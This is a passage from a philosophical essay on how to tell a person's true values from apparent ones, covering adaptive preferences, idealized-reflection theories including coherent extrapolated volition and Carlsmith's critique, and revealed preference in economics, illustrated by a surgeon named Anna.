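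- In character planning, higher-order preferences shape lower ones, whereas in sour grapes mere drives do the shaping. But a wife who wants to be perfectly obedient may unconsciously suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes. In this example, which Colburn takes from Marilyn Friedman, the higher preference does the shaping, and it may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women.

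The fox's preference is a problem, in Colburn's view, because its true explanation has to remain hidden from him. Colburn calls an influence covert if it would stop being the explanation once the person became aware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience go out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the advertisements, they might find independent reasons for buying a tub or regard the desire as a nuisance, but either way the old explanation would no longer be sufficient. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while recognizing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The swimmer, by contrast, knows exactly why she took up swimming. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) makes the absence of covert explanations the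 test of authenticity.

This is a better distinction than any of Elster's, and it doesn't condemn every preference whose causes a person doesn't know. It is less clear that covertness is itself a fault. Bruckner (2011) replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. The fox has a false belief about the grapes, and we could criticize him for that alone. But a violinist who fails to get into a conservatory might, without noticing why, lose interest in performing and come to enjoy teaching. Her preference may have a covert explanation, at least for the first few months, but she tells herself nothing false about soloists, and it is hard to name anything she has got wrong. Colburn would answer that she hasn't decided for herself what is worthwhile, but that is also true of a great many preferences we are content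 to call our own.

### Process and content

Economists and development workers took up adaptive preferences for a different reason. If poor people ask for little, a policy that aims to satisfy preferences will give them little. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier. Their answers may therefore be a poor guide to their health, and we can't tell from them whether the women had stopped wanting better health or had only stopped complaining.

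The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Jayamma earned less than the men, had no chance of promotion to more skilled work and did not think the arrangement was wrong. In her criticism, Nussbaum compares what Jayamma accepts with a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, including health and control over one's working life. This criticism does not depend on finding a hidden mechanism in Jayamma's mind.

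Serene Khader, who also writes about women and development, defines a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if we would expect her to give it up under better ones. This definition focuses on how the preference affects the person's life, and it allows that she may be a competent chooser. A woman who eats last so that her husband will not beat her may be choosing the best option she has, and she may have no deeper attachment to eating last.

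Two invented cases show how these accounts differ. A smoker finds that cigarettes have become too expensive and, without noticing the connection, comes to think smoking is disgusting. A factory worker sees that she will never get equal pay and deliberately trains herself to stop wanting it.

| Account | What it judges | The smoker's disgust | The worker's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | process | suspect | not suspect |
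| Colburn | process | suspect while its explanation must stay hidden from him | not suspect |
| Nussbaum | content | not suspect | suspect |
| Khader | content, plus the conditions in which it arose and would change | not suspect | suspect, if we expect fairer conditions to change it |

The accounts reach opposite conclusions because they address different complaints. Elster and Colburn ask whether a preference is the person's own. Nussbaum is mainly concerned with what people should have to settle for, and the worker's acceptance could be entirely her own without making the conditions she accepts any less unjust. Anyone who concludes that a preference isn't really the person's because it is "adaptive" treats the second complaint as if it were the first. Khader's third condition is closer to the first complaint, since it concerns what the woman herself would want under other conditions. But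 if the worker would change her mind in a fairer factory, that alone shows only that her preferences depend on her circumstances, as most people's do.

### Adaptation as such

Dale Dorsey argues that although some adaptive preferences are defective, none is defective because it is adaptive. If the fox believes something false about grapes, or if Jayamma's acceptance leaves her exhausted and poor, we can object to that directly. Bruckner had argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. This test works for the violinist, who on reflection is glad to be a teacher. But it raises the problem of the worn-down addict again, because long deprivation can produce the endorsement as easily as the preference.

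Mistakes about whether a value was acquired in the wrong way do most harm in the case of disability. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not choose to be rid of their disabilities, and others sometimes dismiss this as sour grapes. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger's 1999 study used semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Among those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent, though outside observers tend to assume that such lives are undesirable. Whether or not they rated their lives highly, people linked quality of life to a balance of body, mind and spirit and to harmonious relationships with others.

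We can't tell from the figure whether these people had adapted, because we would expect the same figure whether they had lowered their standards or their lives were going well. The reasons they gave are more useful. Good relationships are an ordinary reason to think one's life is going well, and we would not normally look for a hidden explanation when someone gives it.

Elizabeth Barnes argues that it is circular to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference. To treat a disabled woman's satisfaction as an adaptation to misfortune, we must already believe that disability is a misfortune, so the diagnosis can't be evidence that it is. Barnes compares disability with other minority characteristics, such as being gay. Many gay people would not want to be straight, and it would be absurd to explain this as an adaptation to misfortune, even when being gay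 has made their lives much harder. Her argument still leaves some reports of contentment open to challenge. A doctor could have examined Sen's widows and compared their health with what they said about it, but no medical examination can show that a deaf woman is wrong to be content with her life as a whole.

### Nobody chose where they started

Any test of origin faces a deeper difficulty, because nobody chose the origins of their values. We judge our upbringing by standards we largely got from it. Even reflection that feels independent may be the product of outside influences, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the problem of origins. Cyr uses this point to argue against the view that a bad history removes responsibility altogether. When people first become responsible for what they do, he argues, their characters are still entirely a matter of luck. If they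 can still be responsible, and Beth's new character is no more a matter of luck than theirs, she can be responsible too.

How troubling this is depends on why manipulation seemed objectionable. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations, one that the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions, the other that manipulation damages her psychological and volitional capacities. If the first is right, ordinary people are in much the same position as Beth, since none of us has ultimate control over what made us. The second lets us distinguish a good education from the sect's, but it doesn't easily explain what is wrong when manipulators leave their victim's capacities intact.

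The philosopher G. A. Cohen saw the problem in his own beliefs. In 1961 he could have gone to Harvard as a graduate student, but he chose Oxford. Philosophers trained at Oxford at the time mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction and believed he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. But having studied at Oxford was hardly a reason to think the distinction sound. He thought the same was true of many people's religious and political convictions, including his own.

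Cohen was disturbed by the thought that he might have no better grounds for his beliefs than he would have had for different ones if he had gone to Harvard. He did not conclude that such beliefs are false, or that people should drop them. Learning that a belief has this kind of origin gives us a reason to look for grounds that someone with a different upbringing could recognize, and if the belief has such grounds, we can reasonably keep it. Some philosophers raise a similar worry about moral beliefs in general, because evolution may have shaped them regardless of whether they are true.

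The argument has less force against caring than against belief. Cohen's two possible selves hold contradictory beliefs, so at least one must be mistaken. If a woman had moved to a different town, she would have married somebody else and loved him, but that gives her no reason to doubt that she loves her husband.

Anna's love of her children has a history too. Hormones, broken nights and years of living together helped to produce it, along with a society that expects mothers to feel it. Anna didn't choose these influences or examine them at the time, and if she had conceived a month later, she would now love a different child just as much. If an unchosen origin were enough to make her ambition a merely apparent value, her love would be one as well. Anna's sister therefore has to find something wrong with the parents' praise in particular.

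She might say, following Christman, that a child whose parents are warm only when she succeeds can't risk asking whether success is worth having. If Anna's parents were like that, their praise inhibited reflection in a way that the broken nights presumably did not. This difference counts against Anna's drive as it was when she was twelve. It is weaker evidence against the drive now that she is a 45-year-old surgeon who has had thirty years to think about it. Mele's later condition doesn't apply to her, since nobody overturned values she had already made her own.

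On Colburn's account, the verdict depends on what sustains Anna's drive to operate today. She may say that she operates because people need operations, when in fact she is still working for her parents' approval and would lose heart if she realised it. In that case her devotion to surgery has a covert explanation. If she can talk freely about her parents and still wants to operate, it probably doesn't. The same goes for her love of her children, which would easily survive her learning that hormones contribute to it. Her sister could learn more by watching how Anna treats a difficult case that nobody will ever praise her for than by going over their childhood again.

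## What a person would value with full information and reflection

When someone is about to resign in a temper, her friends tell her to sleep on it because they expect her to judge better in the morning. Idealization tests develop this idea into a theory, on which a person's true values are what she would favour if she knew more, thought more clearly and had time to reflect. The fifth fact about Anna matters here because her two imagined months would leave her wanting different hours.

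The general formula is that X is valuable for a person A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after idealization. "Favour" may mean desire, judge good or plan to pursue, depending on the theory. Someone who thinks that friendship is good whatever anyone feels about it can accept the formula without the word "because". He can say that a fully informed person would favour friendship because she sees that it is good, just as a strong chess player favours a good move because her skill lets her see that it is good. Including "because" rules out this explanation. Friendship is then good for Anna because the idealized Anna would favour it, and there is no prior fact about its value for her to get wrong.

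*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two cases that show why actual desires seem a poor guide to what is good for a person. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. A man would love pineapple but has no wish to try it. Most idealization theories are mainly about what is good for a person, so applying these cases to true values takes some care. Pineapple may well be good for the man who has never tasted it, but it would be odd to say that he truly values it already. Idealization can discredit a value that a person has or credit her with one that she has never had, but only the discrediting fits easily with the way people talk about true and apparent values.

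### Four versions

John Stuart Mill proposed a test that later philosophers used as a model. As Sobel explains it, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of the two. Later philosophers disagreed about how to acquaint her with the options and which of her attitudes then count.

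In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, while nobody praises, blames or tries to persuade her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or result from it. He thought, for example, that a child who goes without something may grow up wanting it far too much, and that the excess would fade if the adult kept bringing the facts to mind. Anna's drive might be like that if affection was scarce at home, but whether it would fade is an empirical question. If it survived any number of reminders that she no longer has to earn anyone's love, Brandt would have to call it rational, whatever her sister thought of its origins.

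Peter Railton treated a person's idealized, fully informed self as an adviser, who considers what she would want her actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk, which would remind him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. If we instead simply copied the idealized self's own desires, we would have to conclude that maps are of no use to anybody, because a fully informed person doesn't need them.

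David Lewis's theory of value relies less on information and more on imagination. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. A childless man could know every statistic about parenthood and still be far from imagining it fully. Lewis gave second-order desires an authority that Watson had denied them. According to Sobel, Michael Smith similarly objected that theories which ground reasons in desires have no basis for preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger.

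Smith's own version, from 1994, is the most demanding. On this version, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires. Smith added that all fully rational people would have to agree about what to want in her position, and that if they did not, there would be no such reasons. This makes the theory less useful for identifying a particular person's values, because if every rational person in Anna's position would want the same thing, we learn little about what matters to Anna in particular by finding out what it is.

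### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Suppose Anna, a surgeon, is choosing between keeping her present job, taking a part-time post and leaving surgery. On a full-information theory, her fully informed self must compare these options by knowing what each life would be like, including what it would be like to be the person she would become. Several philosophers, including David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995, doubted that one mind could know all this.

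Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Nobody can sample all the first kisses she might have had, because after the first she can't experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. We might imagine wiping her memory after each one and restoring all the memories at the end, but a woman who remembers two hundred first kisses may be too bewildered to judge any of them well. We could instead give her reports written by people who had each had only one, but she would learn only what a description can convey.

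Rosati's difficulty concerns character more than memory. How a life seems from the inside depends partly on the traits of the person living it. A contented part-time surgeon has let some of her ambitions fade, and the improved Anna can't fully appreciate that contentment unless her own ambitions fade too. But then she can't also feel what running a department is like for an ambitious woman. If she adopts each outlook in turn, she never judges both lives at once, and if she has some third temperament, she judges both as an outsider.

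Partial information can still be useful. Anna can learn something from a trial month on shorter hours without knowing every life she might have led, and people find out about most careers by asking those who have had them. The difficulty arises for the claim that one complete survey of her possible lives *makes* some of them good for her. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, but he accepts that an idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast.

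David Velleman's 1988 objection to Brandt would apply even if memory and temperament caused no trouble. A person has to represent facts in words, figures or pictures, and the form she chooses can affect what she wants. The same operation can be described as one that nine in ten patients survive or one that kills one in ten. If Anna thinks of her absence from home as thirty extra hours a week, she may find it tolerable. If she pictures her youngest child waiting at the window, she may not. Brandt asked for vividness, but that favors whatever is easiest to picture, and one child at a window is easier to picture than a year's worth of patients. It is sensible to advise Anna to think about the facts in many different ways, but the theory also has to specify how much time she should spend picturing the child at the window, and the facts don't determine that.

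### Why listen to the improved self?

Even if someone could carry out the idealization, we would need a reason to accept the result. David Enoch asked for one in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", which Sobel summarizes and tries to answer. Enoch compares idealizing a person to maintaining a watch. We clean a watch and charge its battery because we want it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning it would not make it more accurate. Likewise, someone who thinks value is independent of us has a good reason to idealize whoever is judging it. A subjectivist, who thinks a person's own attitudes make things valuable for her, seems to lack that reason.

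Subjectivists could also defend idealizing by pointing out that idealized desires give more believable verdicts than actual ones. Enoch thought that a theory needs more in its favour than that, since we could construct many theories with believable verdicts. Lewis had pointed out that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replied that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value to find. He conceded only that his argument does not count against revisionists, who accept that ordinary thinking contains this assumption and propose to replace it. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, because subjectivists who idealize, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, have typically presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

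Sobel's own answer begins with a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, makes sure he is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. She can do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. The only fact her precautions help the taster get right is what each flavour is like to eat. In the same way, idealization is supposed to give a person an accurate idea of each way her life might go before her desires count. A desire formed without this is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she falsely imagines.

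Enoch also argued that subjectivists should by default give authority to all of a person's actual desires, because only these connect what is good for her with the person she now is. Sobel finds this incoherent. People reject some of their actual desires, but hardly anyone feels alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to an unfamiliar town ask the locals where to eat, and they don't see the preferences they form from the answers as a threat.

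This seems enough to show that a subjectivist can have a reason to idealize. Enoch was not persuaded, and in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to philosophers who make value depend on our responses but privilege some responses over others.

A more serious weakness of the ice-cream comparison is the assumption that tasting pistachio reveals what a person likes without changing it. A month in charge of a ward would show Anna what the job is like, but it might also turn her into someone who likes it. If a month can do both, a more accurate forecast is not clearly a more accurate measure of what she values today.

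One way to avoid this problem is to count only what people already want for its own sake, and to use information to correct their choice of means. Sobel attributes this approach to Donald Hubin, who treats a person's disappointment on getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This more modest test may be all we need for the woman and her sweetheart, but it doesn't help when someone wants conflicting things for their own sake, as Anna does.

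Dorsey thinks that subjectivism does require idealization, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose, and that both critics and defenders have failed to notice how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, sets out Dorsey's account of valuing, on which what a person values is whatever she would judge, in proper conditions, to be good for her in itself. On this account, idealization is part of valuing something, rather than a way to replace a person's values with better ones. This helps with the question of true values because it explains how someone could be wrong about what she already values. Anna may have opinions about her own good that she has never put together, and proper conditions might simply let her do so. But if two sets of conditions are equally proper and lead her to different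 beliefs, we still need a way to say which belief reveals what she values.

### Extrapolating everyone

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further in one another's company. The AI would act on these idealized wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky called this goal humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He didn't want the AI to act on its programmers' moral opinions.

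His simplest illustration is a person choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She picks box A because she believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B, so in a sense she wants box B. Few people would object to a machine that handed her box B, because she was mistaken only about means. But a machine that worked out what she would want if she were the person she wishes to be might have to change her ends as well, and the diamond example is no guide to that.

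Enoch's challenge applies only to supporters of this proposal who also claim that the extrapolated wishes are what make the outcome good. The proposal itself is a plan for what a machine should do. Someone who believes that values are independent of us could still support it, because wiser people would be more likely to discover what those values are.

Yudkowsky considered his account obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, though he kept the general aim. In 2022 he wrote that it was unworkable as a goal for a first attempt at advanced AI, because what people really value is too complex to get right on the first try. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom found a good deal to recommend the proposal but pointed out that the result could depend on whose wishes are included at the start. Whether to include animals or people not yet born is a moral decision that someone has to make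 before the extrapolation begins.

### Three ways to choose the procedure

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept an idealizing theory, argued in 2021 that there is no satisfactory way to specify the idealization. He begins with an easy case, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written a single goal, making paperclips, into one place in its code. We could make the robot better informed while checking that its goal stayed the same, though we would hardly need to, since we could read the goal in the code. People have no single place where their values are written, only a tangle of wants, opinions and habits that the idealization has to turn into a coherent set of values. We can't require the procedure to preserve a person's values, because on this theory her values are whatever comes out of it. For the reason Enoch gave, we also can't require it to find an independent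 truth. Yet some procedures are clearly unacceptable, such as a blow to the head, which can change what someone values.

Subtler influences are harder to classify. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers the book a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. We have to decide whether the fully informed, reflective version of her has read it. One possible test disqualifies any influence that could have persuaded her of anything, as a hypnotist's might. That test would also disqualify the way people grow fond of their home town, since they would have grown just as fond of a different one, and it might not disqualify the novel, which may work only because of what it says.

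Nothing much like a human being could have full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light that carry out some computation, and it can explain the appeal only by saying that the computation is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of contented puppies instead, but the being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. If the procedure that produced the being was proper, the theory implies that the warning is correct. But Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether the being is a wiser version of himself or something that merely started out as him.

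A defender of idealization has three ways to specify the procedure. She can specify it independently of the person's attitudes, base it on his actual attitudes, or base it on the attitudes he would have after idealization.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, because someone who has it can't discover later that she overlooked something. But it makes no allowance for a person who would rather keep a comforting illusion, and it may leave her conflicts unresolved. If the facts Anna knows now don't settle how to weigh a school concert against an operating list, as followers of David Hume would expect, the remaining facts won't either. The procedure therefore has to include some way of resolving conflicts. It might balance her reactions to particular cases against general principles until the two fit together, which philosophers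 call reflective equilibrium, or it might have many copies of her debate and vote. Both methods leave choices open, such as how much a simple principle should count against a strong reaction. In science we may prefer simple theories because they are more often true, but that reason doesn't apply here. Even the usual preference for a calm state of mind over a passionate one is a judgment about which feelings to trust.

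The person's actual attitudes could settle these choices. Rosati's similar proposal, as Sobel summarizes it, appeals to the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. Carlsmith treats Yudkowsky's appeal to the people we wish we were as the same kind of view. But he doubts that most people have a settled plan, even an implicit one, for working out their values. What they would choose if forced to might depend on the weather, or on which books they happened to read first. Someone torn between two aims may be equally torn about how to decide between them. Telling her to use the best method wouldn't help, just as a committee that disagrees about voting rules can't resolve the disagreement by voting.

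It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about procedure should overrule all her other attitudes. Watson made the same objection to second-order volitions, and it applies equally here. And if her present attitudes fix the procedure, she can't be wrong about it. The boy from the closed sect might sincerely favour a way of reflecting that never exposed his beliefs to doubt, and by this test that would be the right way for him. Most of us think we can be wrong about how to reflect. If Anna found that her favourite method of reflection would make her stop caring about her patients, she could reasonably treat that as a reason to distrust it.

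It is circular to appeal to the procedure the boy would choose if he were better informed, because that depends on his idealized attitudes, and we need a procedure to find out what those are. We could instead accept any procedure that people end up approving of once they have gone through it, but this approval is too easy to arrange. When the dean has Beth brainwashed, he can have the brainwashers make her grateful for it. A manipulator could also make her care only about paperclips and believe that she had finally understood what matters.

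Extra checks don't remove the problem. Suppose ten copies of Anna deliberate for a thousand years, and ten more have to approve each step. We can still ask why not a hundred copies or a million years, and wherever we stop, a more thorough process might have exposed a mistake. This is Frankfurt's regress with imaginary people in place of higher-order desires. Carlsmith could stop when the improvement was good enough if he only wanted an adviser better than his present self, but not if the final verdict is supposed to constitute the truth about his values.

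A reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested a stricter test for ratification, in which the person changes in small steps and each version approves the next in advance. This would protect Beth, who would have refused the dean's first step. It gives less protection to people who begin with conflicting desires because, as the reader admitted, even a modest change may shift the balance between those desires and so affect which later changes the person approves.

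### Whether the routes converge

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same values, and Carlsmith allows that this might happen. A person might read the books in any order, consult any sensible committee of her copies, and still end up with roughly the same values.

Even if a person's possible improved selves disagreed about a good deal, their partial agreement would also be useful, because it could identify some mistakes. If almost none of them wanted a life of eating bricks, such a life would be a mistake for him, even if nothing settled how he should divide his time between music and charity. Similarly, some men are certainly bald, though we can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. There could still be a coherent person whose improved selves all want something monstrous.

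Another of Carlsmith's readers objected that betting on convergence is safe only for people who are undecided about their values. If they defer to a procedure, they will find the answer if the routes agree, and if the routes don't agree, no outcome was better than any other. But a woman who has spent her life caring for refugees and is sure that it was worthwhile has something to lose. If the routes diverge, she may give up a commitment she would have fought for and get the arbitrary result of one route instead.

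Experiments can test whether people trained in reflection are less affected by the order in which they consider things, though they can't show where ideal reflection would lead. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to about 750 academics from other fields and nearly 1,400 people with no graduate degree. Participants judged pairs of moral dilemmas, which different people read in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the other someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad.

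Philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as the other groups. The order also influenced which general principles they later endorsed, including the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the trolley problem, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issue.

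These were judgments on a short questionnaire, and a brief pause is very different from years of thought. Many of the philosophers would have given the same answer in either order. A person who thought about the dilemmas for long enough might also forget which she had read first. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that training and familiarity remove order effects. The effect on principles is the most worrying result, because people use principles to judge later cases. If someone adopts a principle partly because of the order in which she read two stories, the influence of that order could grow as she reflects further.

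### Choosing one's values

Carlsmith concluded that a person must partly create her values, and that she can't leave the whole job to an improved self. Suppose the right thing for her to do is whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. When she asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. She would try to do the right thing, which is what she was asking about in the first place. She can simply choose, but then the theory hasn't helped her do so.

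On this view, a person's possible idealized selves are advisers, and she decides how far to trust them. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject the villain, along with whatever in himself would have led him to become one. If he would become a villain under apparently ideal conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

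Carlsmith admits that he has no full account of how a choice like this differs from an arbitrary pick. He notes that it doesn't feel like choosing between two identical tins of soup, because the person isn't indifferent. But the unwilling addict wasn't indifferent either, and his caring about the outcome didn't explain why one of his desires had more authority than the other. Also, if the choice creates the value, the person can't choose wrongly, yet people who face such choices are often afraid that they will. The view is most convincing when it is limited to cases where someone has corrected her false beliefs and learned what the options are like, but is still divided.

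### Anna's two months

Anna may be close to that position. Suppose both months are fair, so that nobody deceives her, flatters her or wears her out. In the quiet month she learns what ordinary evenings with her children are like, and in the month on the ward she learns how much good she can do when she is in charge. She would cut her hours after the quiet month but not after the month on the ward.

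Railton's theory seems to give Anna two advisers who disagree. Brandt would have her keep both sets of facts vividly in mind, but he can't tell her how often to think of the evenings and how often of the ward. If fully rational people could disagree as the two Annas do, Smith would have to conclude that she has no reason to prefer either timetable. On Sobel's view, each month provides part of an accurate forecast, so the obvious next step is to give her both.

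We can't tell from the fifth fact what she would want after both months. Suppose she could go through them in either order. If she ended up wanting shorter hours each time, the month on the ward must have left something out, and by this test the priority she gives to work would be only apparent. If she wanted whatever the most recent month had made her want, her preference would keep switching with further months. If the first month affected how she saw the second, she would be much like the readers of the trolley cases. Idealization would reveal something definite about the hours she prefers only if the order made no difference.

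Even if the order did matter, the two Annas would disagree about little except how many hours she should work. Nothing in the case suggests that either would stop loving her children or want to give up surgery. If both would keep both commitments, a colleague who called her family only a distraction would be wrong by either version's standards, and so would her sister if she said that Anna cared nothing for surgery. There may be no fact about Anna that settles how many hours she should work, in which case she will have to decide on a number and try to live by it.

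She also has to decide which month to take first. She can already predict how each would affect her, so if she books the quiet month, she has partly decided to cut her hours. The hospital manager who offers her the ward may influence the result as much as any argument she hears there.

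## Reading a person's values off their behaviour

An economist might skip the two imagined months and look at what Anna has actually chosen. She has had thousands of chances to go home on time and has turned most of them down. The theory of revealed preference, which economists trace to Paul Samuelson, holds that those choices show what she wants, because a person who takes one option when she could have had another prefers the one she took. If all her choices are consistent in certain ways, an economist can describe them with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that she always takes the available option with the highest one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject much of this approach but grant that it has been wildly successful and that modern economics rests on it.

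Inferring values from behaviour is appealing partly because choosing means giving something up. Anna loses nothing by telling her sister that her children matter more than her work, but she misses supper at home whenever she works late.

### Choices that change when nothing important does

Revealed preference theory works only if people choose the same way whenever they have the same options, and often they don't. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Far more new employees ended up in the plan than when they had to sign up, although everyone was free to join or leave under either rule. We have no reason to think that the people hired after the change cared more about their old age. A defender of the theory could reply that the employees were avoiding paperwork, but they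 would have to dislike it very much to give up years of savings to avoid it.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) recounts.

Anna's refusal of leave could be a default effect. Suppose her hospital cancels any leave that a surgeon hasn't claimed by March, and she never sends in the form. If the hospital instead booked the leave for her and asked her to write in to cancel it, she might not do that either, and would end up taking the leave. Her patients and her children would matter to her just as much under either rule. But an economist who saw her under the first rule would conclude that she prefers work to leave, and one who saw her under the second would conclude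 the opposite.

### Subtracting the mistakes

Behavioural economists commonly treat a choice as the result of a true preference plus an error. If they can work out how the error arises, they can subtract it and base policy on the preference that remains. Philosophers of economics call this preference purification.

In the simplest version, the errors are random. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model of this kind in machine learning makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. Suppose Anna stays late at the hospital nine evenings in ten. The odds of her staying are then 9 to 1, so

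β × (U(stay) − U(home)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If β is 1, staying is 2.2 units better for her than going home, and if β is 0.1, it is 22 units better. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because she prefers to stay in both cases. But a β of −1 fits her evenings equally well. Going home is then 2.2 units better for her, and she tends to pick the worse option. The usual model rules this out by requiring β to be at least zero, but nothing in her timetable justifies that restriction.

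The model also treats the tenth evening as a slip. But if Anna went home that evening to hear her daughter play in a concert, it may have been the one time she acted on what she cares about most. And if she stays late every other night because she expects the paperwork to take twenty minutes and it takes two hours, an economist who assumes that errors are random will conclude that she strongly prefers to stay.

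Economists can also model systematic errors, such as giving too much weight to the present, but first they have to decide which parts of a person's behaviour are errors. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that relies on choices alone. They distinguished the options a person has from the conditions in which she chooses, such as which option is the default. One option is unambiguously better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. Suppose Anna can work fifty or seventy hours a week and accepts whichever is the default, but never accepts ninety hours when either is available. By this criterion, fifty and seventy hours are both better for her than ninety, but neither is better than the other.

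This seems to describe fairly what her choices establish, and it requires no theory about her mind. But the more her choices depend on the conditions, the fewer options the criterion can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to discard some choices, for instance when there is evidence that a person misunderstood her options. That is reasonable if Anna misread the leave form. If she understood it and left it in a drawer, it is much less clear what mistake an economist would be correcting.

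### The rational agent inside

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that purification depends on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside the person and can act on the world only through a faulty psychological shell. Economists who subtract the errors think they are finding out what this inner agent wants. But psychologists explain choices through factors such as attention, memory and mood, and their explanations give us no reason to believe in an inner agent.

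Suppose a customer in a cafeteria chooses whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. He may have no false beliefs about either and may not have reasoned badly, so his choices need not mean that he really prefers fruit and that the display sometimes leads him astray. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that even someone with unlimited powers of reasoning could feel more like cake when it was in front of him. Better reasoning would help him get what he wants, but what he wants might still depend on where the cake is.

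*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) cites a reply by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks economists can usefully attribute a stable preference to someone without supposing that it exists somewhere inside her. He treats a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to her, so it requires no inner agent. But he recognizes that postulating such preferences is a problem if we can't learn about them from what people do.

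Bernheim's later work suggests another reply, which is to defer to the decisions a person made while processing information well. An economist can do that without believing in an inner agent. It doesn't help with the cafeteria, though, because the customer processes the information equally well on both days. Purification is easiest to defend in the cases nobody disputed, where we can point to a particular false belief.

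### Preferences made on request

People may often have no stable preference for their behaviour to reveal. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. The usual explanation is that people think mostly about the size of the prize when naming a price, and more about the chance of winning when choosing.

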